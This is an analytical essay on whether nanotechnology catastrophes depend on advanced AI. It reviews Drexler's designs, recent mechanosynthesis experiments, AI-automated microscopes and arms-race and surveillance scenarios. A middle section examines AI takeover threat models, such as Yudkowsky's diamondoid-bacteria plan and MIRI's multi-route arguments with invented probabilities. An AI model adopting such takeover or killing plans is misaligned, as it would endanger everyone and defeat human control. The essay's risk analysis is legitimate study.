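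Efforts to stop terrorists could lead to tyranny without any war. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and human officers decide how to respond. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He doesn't recommend building it, and he leaves most of the discussion of its dangers to others. But if nanofactories were widespread, governments would have an unusually good excuse to build something like it.

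### How much of this needs advanced AI

Several of these scenarios depend on very capable software. Phoenix and Treder pointed this out for "smart" weapons, which respond to their surroundings. An engineer can paste a motor into a design in seconds, but getting a real robot to use it properly takes much longer. They expected software to be most of the work in developing such weapons, so a factory that could build a prototype in hours would not necessarily produce a new kind of weapon every week.

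Gubrud's fastest scenarios rely more heavily on AI. He thought an arms build-up might take as little as a day, and that AI equal to human intelligence could automate it completely. He also observed that people, who get tired and make mistakes, had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. Without advanced AI, people would still have to design the weapons, organise supplies and plan the attack. A shortage of pilots would also limit how many drones a country could use, even if it could make a billion of them.

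Some weapons need very little intelligence. Cruise missiles already follow programmed routes, and small drones can recognise some targets with ordinary software. Uranium centrifuges and nuclear warheads work without AI. If people could make these things in vast numbers at very low cost, they could fight a war that killed billions without transformative AI. Such a war would probably take weeks or months rather than hours, leaving more time to negotiate, but governments would still have reasons to enter an arms race and to strike first.

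Bostrom's surveillance system depends on AI, since no government could hire enough people to watch everyone. But the software would only have to interpret sound and video and pass suspicious cases to a human officer, which falls well short of transformative AI. So a government without advanced AI could plausibly become a world tyranny, though it would be harder to keep power permanently while it depended on the loyalty of human officials.

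Obedient AI would not remove any of these dangers, and it could make several of them worse. It would write the software that weapons designers are slow to produce, and it could direct drones that would otherwise lack pilots. Gubrud argued that AI able to run military production by itself would make arms races unstable even if molecular assemblers proved impossible. If such AI came first, nanotechnology might only intensify an arms race already under way. Nanotechnology weapons would be an independent existential risk only if people could build the factories without help from such AI.

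## Whether people could build advanced nanotechnology without advanced AI

If physics or chemistry makes nanofactories impossible, AI couldn't build one either, and no scenario that depends on one could happen. If they are possible, AI would have to design them only if human researchers could never do some part of the work.

### Drexler, Smalley and the National Academies

Drexler's case rests on calculations of what nanotechnology could do if somebody built it. *Nanosystems* describes parts with a tensile strength of 5 × 10^10 pascals, more than 20 times that of strong steel, and computers that perform 10^16 instructions per second per watt. Drexler said much less about how to build such machines.

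The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought the machines could not work. He argued that a robot arm that placed atoms one at a time would need fingers to hold them. Those fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat for the space and too sticky to let go of an atom once it had bonded to them.

Drexler answered, in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes have none, yet they join molecules in exact places. Smalley replied that controlling a reaction this way would take "something very much like an enzyme", a passage that the blogger bhauth later quoted at the top of *grey goo is unlikely* (2023). Smalley added that enzymes work in water, and that nobody can make steel or silicon chips in water. Drexler responded that a nanofactory would be dry and contain no enzymes.

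Both men had a point, but ribosomes are soft and wet, and nothing in nature shows that stiff, dry machinery could do what ribosomes do. Nobody who spoke to Open Philanthropy for its 2015 investigation suggested that the exchange had settled the matter.

Official reviews didn't settle the question either. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature, though its few remarks seem to concern Drexler's older idea of free-moving assemblers. A US National Academies committee examined the question in 2006 at the request of Congress. It identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a forecast, because nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of a real system. It recommended funding experiments.

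### The case against nanobots

bhauth gives fifteen reasons to think that worrying about grey goo is a waste of time. They concern "nanobots", which bhauth defines as microscopic self-replicating machines with "fundamental mechanistic differences from all biological life that make them superior". Some are easy to set aside because they concern ideas that Drexler didn't propose, such as melting the building material as a hobbyist's 3D printer does. The better ones are about vacuum, diamond and robot arms.

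Tiny parts tend to stick together unless liquid surrounds them, so a dry machine the size of a bacterium would jam. A vacuum inside it would be worse, because the machine would have to keep taking in raw material and gas would leak in each time. A pump small enough to fit would use too much energy for the machine to compete with ordinary bacteria, if such a pump could work at all.

Freitas envisioned replicators made of diamond, which is hard to make and even harder to take apart. Adding carbon atoms to diamond requires a high vacuum and fragments so reactive that they would destroy any enzyme-like device nearby. bhauth writes that there is also no way to remove the carbon atoms later at low temperature, and asks how a machine with a diamond shell could ever replicate.

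A free-living machine has to make its own fuel and building blocks, and bhauth argues that only enzymes can do this, because they grip and release molecules by changing shape. Anything that flexible shakes violently at room temperature, so a robot arm with an enzyme on the end could not place atoms exactly. A machine with all the enzymes it needs to make its own fuel and building blocks is already most of a bacterium, and robot arms would add little except the ability to build more arms.

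These objections are strong against a machine that has to work outdoors, but much weaker against a nanofactory. A factory can have full-sized vacuum pumps, purified feedstock and mains electricity, and it doesn't have to outcompete bacteria. One commenter noted that energy could cross a vacuum wall as electricity or mechanical motion. Researchers had already simulated tools for placing carbon on diamond that don't resemble enzymes, and another commenter asked what was wrong with those.

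Heat is a problem for factories too. Drexler designed a mechanical computer in which sliding rods block or release one another. A commenter used his own figures for energy loss to estimate how far random thermal motion would push a rod during each cycle. The result was roughly 0.7 nanometres, about the design's error threshold. A factory could use electronic chips instead, but it would still need moving parts that heat doesn't push out of position.

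Other commenters replied that life is already a self-replicating nanotechnology and has covered a planet. bhauth's definition deliberately excludes life, since a nanobot no better than a bacterium would lose out to bacteria. But a replicator can spread without being a better machine, as biologists fear mirror bacteria would. bhauth told a reader who asked about mirror life that it would be no more capable or efficient than ordinary life and was not very worrying. However, bhauth called artificial pathogens in general a major concern.

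Even if bhauth is right about every nanobot, people could still build a catastrophic replicator with biotechnology. Unlike a nanofactory, it could not manufacture drones or centrifuges.

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* makes a similar point about much larger machines, citing Carl Feynman's estimate that ordinary-sized self-replicating machinery could double in about five weeks. At that rate, one tonne of machines would become a billion tonnes in about three years. But the machines would have to do every job in a mine, a refinery and a workshop without people, which may require advanced AI. Drexler's factory is appealing partly because it would make everything by repeating a few simple operations.

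### From loose atoms to bonded carbon

The first of those operations is to put a chosen atom in a chosen place and bond it there. The two main routes to this are the "hard" one, which uses scanning probe microscopes that image a surface by moving a very fine tip across it, and the "soft" one, which uses biological molecules such as proteins and DNA.

Scientists have been moving individual atoms into place for decades. At the end of the 1980s, researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms, but these were only weakly bound to the metal beneath them. By 2003, another group had used mechanical force alone to move selected silicon atoms, which do form strong bonds.

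Freitas and his co-author Ralph Merkle wanted to do this with carbon on diamond. Their Nanofactory Collaboration simulated a tool made of small diamond-like cages, with two germanium atoms holding a pair of carbon atoms at the tip. The tool would press the pair onto a diamond surface and then pull away. In an early simulation, it failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and a version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium version worked reliably. Two of the tools would also fuse if their carbon ends met. According to a plan published by the Lifeboat Foundation, a first demonstration on real diamond would take an estimated $5 million and five years if there were no major technical hitches.

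The experimental side stalled early. The physicist Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham started work on diamond in 2008, and after ten months had only a few poor images of the surface. Diamond is so hard that it easily damages the microscope's tip, and each time this happened the researchers had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. They switched to silicon and used the tip to flip a mechanical switch on the surface. They never placed a carbon atom on diamond, and the collaboration seems to have faded away in the early 2010s.

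CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company backed by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government, has got carbon placement to work on silicon since 2023, when a reviewer could fairly have called the field dead. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* points out that Freitas and Merkle's co-authorship of the company's three main papers connects the experiments to more than two decades of theory.

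The company began by inverting the scanning tunneling microscope. Normally a sharp tip scans a flat surface, and the tip's chemistry is unpredictable because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) made the probe flat and scattered tall molecules across the surface facing it. Each molecule stands on three legs and acts as a tip of known structure. It images the flat probe and can also react with it, so the building happens on the probe.

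The molecule's head is a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. A voltage knocks off the iodine, leaving the carbon extremely reactive. The researchers then set the voltage to zero, line up the molecule with one atom on the probe, and bring the two together in steps of 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) until something changes. In their first test, the molecule pulled a single chosen hydrogen atom off the probe in 27 of 28 trials.

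In May 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reported the next step, adding atoms. The team covered the silicon with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms to make a gap. They pressed the carbon pair against the gap so that it bonded to the silicon, then pulled back until its bond to the molecule broke. This left the carbon in the right place in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent). The team drew an X with nine pairs (18 atoms) and added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

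This gets around Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, at least for one reaction. Future Timeline (2026) explains that the tool carries the carbon as part of its own structure and the link breaks as the tool withdraws, so nothing has to pick up and release a loose atom. The reaction also needs no enzyme. But the experiment took place in a vacuum near absolute zero (4 kelvin), so it does nothing to refute bhauth's argument that such chemistry could not run inside a machine operating outdoors.

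A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reported that small changes to the surface or the molecule can change the result. On bare silicon, without the hydrogen, the same molecule left its carbon behind only 54 percent of the time and often tore out a silicon atom instead. To make a tool that would always remove a silicon atom, the researchers replaced the molecule's single germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool succeeded in all 163 attempts, including 100 at 77 kelvin, which a factory could maintain much more easily than 4 kelvin. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten atoms one after another.

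### How much is left to do

The longest carbon-building sequence for which Cowie and colleagues give success rates uses four transfers to build two four-atom chains side by side. The transfers succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time, so the whole sequence should work about 70 percent of the time. Even if every step worked 97 percent of the time, a 100-step part would come out right only about once in 21 tries. For a million-step part to come out right nine times in ten, each step could fail only about once in ten million tries.

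Error correction would relax that requirement. Blue and colleagues have already done a simple version, using the tool to pick up a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left on the surface. But each carbon transfer uses up a molecule that chemists made by conventional means, and the microscope is enormously bigger than the things it builds. A nanofactory would have to recharge its own tools and run about 10^15 of them at once.

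In 2022, before any of these results, Ben Snodin made rough guesses in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, putting the chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible at all at 20 to 70 percent, and the chance for "consequential" APM, the cheap and fast kind, at 5 to 25 percent. Snodin also guessed that researchers had come perhaps a tenth of the way to APM in 35 years, partly because atomic manipulation had hardly improved since IBM's demonstration.

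The last complaint is now out of date. Snodin named the Canadian project as one of the two main efforts aimed at APM and doubted that its approach was the most promising, but listed surprisingly quick progress with scanning probes as one way the forecast could be wrong. The new results are progress of that kind. They are weaker evidence about consequential APM, because Snodin's main worry there was that the machinery might be too unreliable or too expensive to maintain, and nobody has any machinery to test.

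### Building with proteins and DNA

Drexler prefers the soft route. He described to Open Philanthropy a 3D printer made of biological molecules that assemble themselves in water. Light would control motors that move the printing head about a nanometre at a time. The head would uncover a chosen spot on the surface, and building blocks drifting in the water would stick there. The printer would be too floppy to place individual small molecules, but people could use it to make stiffer machines, and use those to make still stiffer ones, until they had a dry nanofactory.

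The soft route is attractive because cells already provide working parts in vast numbers, whereas a microscope handles one molecule at a time. Its weak point is the transition from soft to hard. Richard Jones, a physicist who agrees that the soft route is more promising, told Open Philanthropy's staff that he couldn't see how anyone would make that transition, though he couldn't rule it out. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard route.

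In 2022 Snodin noted that nobody had yet used a protein structure to hold molecules in position and assemble them, which may be the first step toward advanced nanotechnology. Researchers have made more progress with DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) describes how the field has moved from static shapes to moving devices for sensing, drug delivery and nanofabrication. The structures are still too unstable for many uses and hard to manufacture in quantity. There is so far no sign of a machine that could build a stiffer successor.

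### What AI has added so far

AI has probably helped the soft route more. It can predict how proteins fold, as AlphaFold does, and can also design a new protein to have a desired shape. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, counts AI-designed proteins among the foundations that are "no longer hypothetical", along with laboratories where software and robots plan and carry out materials experiments. Ventura still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal. A designer of Drexler's printer would need many new proteins that fit together, so AI protein design removes a real obstacle, though only one of several.

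On the hard route, AI has started to operate the microscopes. Many experiments involve setting a condition, measuring the response and adjusting, sometimes hundreds of times. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has been automating this loop. Yongtao Liu, a scientist there, says that autonomy helps researchers "explore faster", but that they need to understand the machine's choices.

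Another Oak Ridge team used AI to arrange molecules on a copper surface, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). A vision model found the molecules, and a second model learned how to push them by trial and error, receiving a higher reward when a molecule landed on target. Over 25 hours, the system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb, and the electrons in the pattern behaved as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

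That took about 900 moves, or roughly 24 for each molecule, at about a minute per move. One of Drexler's devices would perform 60 million operations in a minute. The AI was also sliding molecules around, as IBM did with xenon, rather than bonding them together. A person still had to repair the tip occasionally.

Still, combining this with the Canadian method, which supplies a fresh tip of known structure for every step, would make sense. Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as one way to classify the images that show whether a step has worked. An AI that could read those images and choose the next move might extend the work from ten steps in a row to thousands. US Department of Energy researchers are also developing a way to sculpt perfectly sharp tips by removing their defects atom by atom, which would help an automated microscope.

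### Whether people need AI or only save time with it

People have so far managed the hard route without using AI for design. Blue and colleagues acknowledge using only one AI, Microsoft Copilot, to imitate peer reviewers and criticise a draft. They designed the molecules themselves, with help from conventional chemistry software.

A nanofactory would have a huge number of parts that all have to work together. It's possible that no human team could design one, but complexity alone doesn't show this. Engineers already design chips with tens of billions of transistors by repeating simple units and using ordinary software to arrange them, and a nanofactory would be highly repetitive too. Snodin adds that very stiff machines might be easier to model than the soft ones that come before them.

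A shortage of experiments may be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of ideas. When Cowie and colleagues pulled their molecule back, the carbon's bond to either the tool or the silicon could break. They calculated the strengths of these bonds as 5.20 and 5.14 electronvolts respectively, which suggested nearly even odds, with the carbon slightly more likely to leave with the tool. Instead, it nearly always stayed on the silicon. A fuller simulation of the movement agrees with the experiment, so better computing does help, but the researchers needed a microscope to find out which calculation to trust.

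An AI designer would face the same difficulty. It could choose better experiments and run them day and night, but somebody would still have to build the equipment, make the molecules and prepare the samples. AI therefore looks more like a way to speed up the work than a way to do something people can't.

bhauth goes further and dismisses the idea that a superintelligence might find a way to build nanobots, comparing it to finding a way to travel faster than light. If someone a little cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann could invent them, bhauth reasons, then bhauth ought at least to be able to see how. This is a poor argument, since experts often fail to see a solution until somebody shows it to them. But it is a useful reminder that a superintelligence has to obey the same chemistry as everyone else. If consequential APM is impossible, as Snodin thought more likely than not,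 then it is impossible for AI too.

AI could speed up the work so much that it would be necessary in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that people would need 150 years to build a nanofactory without transformative AI but only ten with it. Every nanotechnology catastrophe in the next century would then depend on AI, even though people could eventually build a nanofactory without it. Without AI, people might also give up before they finish. Snodin expected the first steps towards APM to have few commercial uses, so companies would have little reason to pay for them. But the Canadian researchers hope their method will be useful for molecular electronics and quantum devices. If it is, the work could pay for itself long before anyone builds a nanofactory.

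Much of the help might come from AI that is far from transformative, such as the vision model at Oak Ridge, which finds molecules in pictures. If tools like that turned a 150-year project into a 50-year one, it would be odd to call the resulting danger an AI risk. Alignment research would not reduce the danger, because the tools would be working as intended and people would still decide what to build and how to use it. On this account the danger passes the no-AI test, which concerns only a world without *advanced* AI.

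However, it is hard to imagine an AI that could develop a nanofactory mostly by itself but do little else. It would have to plan years of experiments, interpret failures and invent new chemistry, and an AI with those abilities would probably transform many other sciences.

Transformative AI is usually defined by its effects. If modest AI tools helped people build nanofactories, and the nanofactories then changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, someone could call the tools transformative because they had brought about the change. Dangerous nanotechnology would then depend on transformative AI almost by definition. A better test is whether the AI would have transformed the world without the nanofactories. By that test, a program that recognises molecules on copper is not transformative.

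## Nanotechnology as a tool of hostile AI, and as a cause of AI risk

A superintelligence might turn a nanofactory against its owners, unlike a program that recognises molecules on copper. The best-known story of how AI could kill everyone involves nanotechnology, and it doesn't require people to have built a nanofactory first.

The scenario comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he describes a superintelligence that designs nanomachines and gets people who don't know what they are making to build the first ones. Those machines then build "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic replicators with diamond-like bodies that live on sunlight and the elements in air. The replicators spread through the atmosphere, hide inside people, and kill everyone at the same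 moment.

Yudkowsky's scenario resembles the two-phase attack that Freitas described in 2000. Its machines need a timer but no intelligence. The AI designs and uses them, whereas in harsimony's goo the AI is inside the machines. People who could make these machines could also use them as a weapon.

Yudkowsky offers this attack as a lower bound rather than a prediction, because a superintelligence should do at least as well as the best plan he can think of and would probably find a better one. He says he uses nanotechnology because people have already analysed in some detail what physics would allow. But the attack sets a lower bound only if it is physically possible. If diamond-based replicators cannot work outdoors, as bhauth argues and Freitas has suspected, he needs a different example.

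He also uses nanotechnology as a benchmark for how capable a dangerous AI would be. Developers could not train an AI through a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, because each attempt would cost too much. The AI would have to apply what it had learned on cheaper, safer tasks, and its developers would have to hope that its good behaviour carried over too. The argument would also work with another very hard task in place of nanotechnology.

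### The argument without diamondoid bacteria

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, tell a takeover story in which they deliberately give the AI no general ability to manufacture with atomic precision. They make most of their case for nanotechnology in an online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. There they guess that a superintelligence could work out something like Drexler's machines, because the task seems to be mostly a matter of thinking. They add that the guess "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book".

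Molecular machines appear at the end of the scenario. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the last chapter is their best guess at technology near its physical limits, and that it doesn't matter how close to those limits an AI could get.

The supplement relies heavily on biology. Algae are solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Evolution has also missed many good designs, because each small change has to be useful by itself. The freely rotating wheel, for example, seems to have evolved only three times, always as part of a molecular machine. This is good evidence that an intelligent designer could improve on biology somehow, but much weaker evidence for Drexler's machines in particular.

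MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the argument more generally. It describes a hypothetical small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people, completing about 200 years of thinking every week. Experiments would seem very slow to them, so they would plan each one as carefully as engineers plan a space probe. They would probably favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which can run tests, build things and attack much faster than anything on a human scale. MIRI expects a superintelligence to try many ways of taking over at once if it has to, and "only one of them needs to work".

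It is unclear how much testing the AI could avoid. MIRI grants that thinking 10,000 times faster would not make technology arrive 10,000 times sooner. The Canadian researchers, for instance, needed an experiment to learn which of their calculations to trust.

News coverage of AI extinction scenarios in September 2026 led with threats other than nanomachines. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens with AI designing an unstoppable disease, starting a nuclear war, or turning the Earth into paper-clip factories. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, begins with news reports of AI models breaking into computers and creating viruses not found in nature. The keywords on Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026) include bioweapons and nuclear, but not nanotechnology.

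The paper-clip story comes closest to Yudkowsky's. Turning a planet into factories would require machines that build more machines very quickly, whether or not they were microscopic.

### Two speculative claims at once

A materials scientist objected to the nanotechnology story in a 2013 LessWrong post called *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI"). The scientist argued that adding nanotechnology to a story about superintelligence can make the story sound more convincing, even though it cannot make it more likely. The scientist also thought this kind of nanotechnology was less likely than superhuman AI.

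If there is a 10 percent chance of a hostile superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that it could build diamondoid bacteria, the combined scenario has a 2 percent chance of being possible. Someone who treats that scenario as the whole case for AI risk will underestimate the danger by a factor of five.

The scientist worried even more about credibility. AI safety researchers want to attract physicists and other people who notice when an explanation skips the hard part. The scientist admitted that hearing about the nanobots first would have been enough to make them dismiss the whole movement as "soft science fiction".

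The scientist's objection rested partly on a picture of the chemistry, in which building nanomachines is like making Lego models by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. Yudkowsky and Soares also use Lego, but they compare ordinary chemistry to shaking the bin and mechanosynthesis to picking up the bricks and putting them in place. The Canadian researchers have now carried out mechanosynthesis on a very small scale, which makes the objection weaker than it was in 2013, though they are still a very long way from a replicator.

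The scientist did not doubt that a smarter-than-human AI could take over by manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing its enemies. A commenter agreed that there were many options and said that nanotechnology was "just one example". So the dispute was mostly about which example to give, and leaving out nanotechnology has not ended it. The Associated Press story quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, who finds the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" even though diseases and nuclear weapons already exist. It also quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety and found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

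However, if a new route replaces each one a critic rules out, and the list ends with technologies nobody has thought of, then evidence about any particular weapon cannot count for much. The argument then depends on the general claim that a far more intelligent opponent would find some way to win. MIRI accepts this and compares the conflict to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. A longer list of weapons will not persuade a reader who doubts that intelligence brings that kind of advantage.

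### How much difference removing nanotechnology would make

If a hostile superintelligence has several independent ways to take over, with chances of success p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here are some invented figures for an AI with five routes, one of which is nanotechnology:

| Assumption | Chance that at least one route works | Chance without nanotechnology |
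|---|---|---|
| Each route has a 30% chance, independently | 83% | 76% |
| Each route has a 30% chance, but all succeed or fail together | 30% | 30% |
| Nanotechnology has an 80% chance and the others 10% each, independently | 87% | 34% |

Having many routes makes takeover much more likely only if the routes are at least partly independent, and they might not be. For example, one alert security team could catch the AI before it tried any of them. But ruling out nanotechnology barely helps in either of the first two rows. It helps a great deal in the third, where the alternatives are poor.

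How good the alternatives are depends on what the AI has to achieve. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that an AI could kill everyone and still fail. If everyone in a society like ours suddenly died, the AI would probably be doomed too, because people run the power stations, mines and chip factories that keep computers working.

A hostile AI would have many ways to kill people, but it may have far fewer ways to replace the work they do. Self-copying nanomachines could kill people and also build the AI's power supply and its next computers. Without them, the AI might need a vast number of ordinary robots. People may well build those robots anyway because they are useful, but that would take years and everyone would see it happening. Ruling out nanotechnology could therefore make a takeover slower and easier to notice, even if it removed only one of many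 weapons. Engineered organisms might still do some of what nanomachines would have done.

Even so, AI matters more than nanotechnology in this scenario. Suppose that hostile AI using nanotechnology accounts for 3 percentage points of existential risk, and that in nine cases out of ten the AI could have succeeded some other way. Making nanotechnology impossible would remove 0.3 points, while making AI safe would remove all 3. That is a good reason to classify the scenario as AI risk, but it doesn't apply to nanotechnology weapons controlled by humans.

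### Cheaper computers and faster AI

Nanotechnology could also make an AI catastrophe more likely without being the weapon, because it could make computers far cheaper.

Drexler's mechanical computers, at 10^16 instructions per second per watt, would need far less power than today's chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 low-precision calculations per second on 700 watts. A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 megawatts, while Drexler's computers would perform the same number of operations on about 10 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger supplies to an electric car. This comparison is approximate because the operations are not quite equivalent. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Drexler and Ralph Merkle later analysed a design that would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, though they made less cautious assumptions.

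Bostrom discussed the danger of better hardware in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the reasoning. More computing power brings advanced AI sooner and lets developers rely on brute force, so they need less understanding of what they are building. It could also create a "hardware overhang", in which there is much more computing power than the first advanced AI needs. Once somebody found the right software, the AI could immediately use the surplus to run many copies of itself or think faster. People would have less time to respond and less chance of limiting the hardware it could reach.

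The guide does say that a very fast intelligence explosion makes it more likely that a single decision-maker ends up in charge, which might prevent a dangerous contest between rivals. That is reassuring only if the decision-maker has good aims.

Umbrello and Baum focus on "takeoff", the period in which an AI goes from below human ability to far above it by writing smarter and smarter versions of itself. Its developers can still train it to behave well during this period, so a faster takeoff gives them less time. They quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who writes that "almost all bets are off" if takeoff is very fast, which he considers very unlikely but increasingly likely as supporting technologies such as nanotechnology improve.

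Umbrello and Baum, however, expect APM to be a relatively small factor in takeoff, because takeoff depends heavily on software. And better computers can speed up a takeoff only if they arrive before it is over.

Atomically precise chips would not have to come from a nanofactory, though. If the Canadian method proves useful for electronics, such chips might speed up AI long before anyone could use the same methods to make weapons.

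Suppose that advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity's future if people build it with ordinary chips, and a 15 percent chance if nanofactories come first. If there is a one-in-ten chance that nanofactories come first, the total risk from AI is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 15% = 10.5%

Half a percentage point of AI risk then depends on nanotechnology, even if the AI never uses a nanomachine. In Ord's terms, nanotechnology is a risk factor for an AI catastrophe. So although some nanotechnology risk is really AI risk, there is also some AI risk that exists only because of nanotechnology.

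### Watching AI projects

Nanotechnology might also help people prevent an AI catastrophe. Nanofactories could make tiny, cheap sensors, which governments could use to find groups developing dangerous AI and check what precautions they were taking. Umbrello and Baum think this could reduce the risk, but they warn that the monitoring would raise serious problems over privacy, intellectual property and relations between states, and might do more harm than good. Overall, they expect APM to make AI more dangerous, possibly much more so if the risk from AI is large and the speed of takeoff matters.

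The same factories would also make AI projects harder to find. MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI, which would mean tracking the relevant hardware and confining the work to a limited number of monitored sites. This is much easier while advanced AI needs specialised chips and enormous amounts of electricity. Inspectors could probably detect a secret nanotechnology arsenal by its energy use, but they could mistake a 10-kilowatt computer for a charging car. They would have to control the nanofactories too, or put sensors almost everywhere, and sensors that widespread would give a government much of what it would need for a permanent tyranny.

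Yudkowsky has described a more drastic way to use nanotechnology to stop dangerous AI projects. An aligned AI would send out nanomachines to destroy every GPU, the kind of chip that runs most advanced AI. He offers this only as a rough measure of how powerful an AI would have to be to prevent anyone else from building a lethal one, not as a recommendation. If such nanomachines are impossible, neither a hostile AI nor people hoping to stop it with a friendly AI could use them as a weapon.

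## Which technology comes first, and how much risk is left without AI

Years before he warned that AI might use nanotechnology to kill everyone, Yudkowsky expected people to do so, and he wanted AI to arrive in time to stop them. In March 1999 he posted a forecast to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical new technologies, and den Otter (1999) quoted it in a reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Yudkowsky's most realistic date for an AI that improved itself beyond human intelligence was 2020, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and thought one could come as early as 2003. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it" and concluded that people couldn't be picky about what kind of superintelligence they got.

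### A race between superweapons and superintelligence

Den Otter, unlike Yudkowsky, thought superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology. Den Otter called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", but argued that a superintelligence, or "Power" in the list's slang, would have everyone else at its mercy. Den Otter wanted to delay the arrival of any Power and to escape the coming trouble in a spacecraft, perhaps to Mars.

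Yudkowsky (1999) replied that the Mars plan had practically no chance of working. He argued that an AI Power might turn out to be kind, while there was no chance of the goo "deciding not to eat you", and that delay would make a devastating war more likely. He concluded that even people who cared only about their own survival should want someone to create a Power "as fast as possible".

This argument doesn't require AI to be safe. Brown (1999), writing the next day, quoted Yudkowsky as calling humanity's treatment by the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip". Yudkowsky added that a happy ending by this route was about ten times as likely as all the other happy endings put together. If humanity's chance of survival was 30 percent, these figures imply roughly the following:

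- AI arrives in time and treats people well: 27 percent
- AI arrives in time and does not: 27 percent
- people survive some other way: 3 percent
- people destroy themselves before AI arrives: 43 percent

Nearly two-fifths of the disaster risk in the forecast came from AI, and the 43 percent covered every other way for civilisation to end first, so the 70 percent was not the chance of extinction by nanotechnology alone. Brown was much more hopeful, and thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving the new technologies even without early AI.

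In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI and said that 2005 would be better. These dates were his estimate of the deadline for beating "other, more destructive technologies into play", not the dates he thought most likely. He allowed that both AI and nanotechnology might advance more slowly.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) quotes another essay from the same period, in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He believed Drexler's rough estimate at the time was 2013. Yudkowsky thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain, and described the situation, in Mitchell Porter's words, as the "race between superweapons and superintelligence." As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first set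 out to build superintelligence itself.

Garfinkel counts Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast as a clear failure. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made it, and has since disowned his early work. Garfinkel also admits to picking bad predictions on purpose, so they are not a fair sample of Yudkowsky's record.

The failure shows what can go wrong when people hurry one dangerous technology to get ahead of another, though it doesn't rule out nanotechnology coming before AI. If somebody had built a superintelligence by 2010, humanity would have taken what Yudkowsky himself estimated was an even chance of disaster to avoid a war that didn't happen.

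### The case for superintelligence first

Bostrom's argument for getting superintelligence first does not depend on predicting when nanotechnology will arrive. In his 2002 paper, he recommended "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people, especially from other technologies. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences to be in place before many independent powers could attack with it.

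The dangerous period begins when somebody can build destructive replicators and ends when people have adequate defences against them. Bostrom expected superintelligence to shorten this period by making progress in nanotechnology much faster, but he thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology might be worth having first if copying human minds into computers were a better route to superintelligence than AI, because nanotechnology would make the copying much easier.

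A long dangerous period could lead some countries to use force against others. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler and that other laboratories will soon catch up. In this scenario, replicators are much easier to make than defences, and designs for replicators are already on the internet. In his view, responsible countries would then have to restrict and monitor assemblers everywhere until the defences were ready. If a country refused to take part and persuasion failed, the responsible countries would have to use force against it, even if it had attacked nobody.

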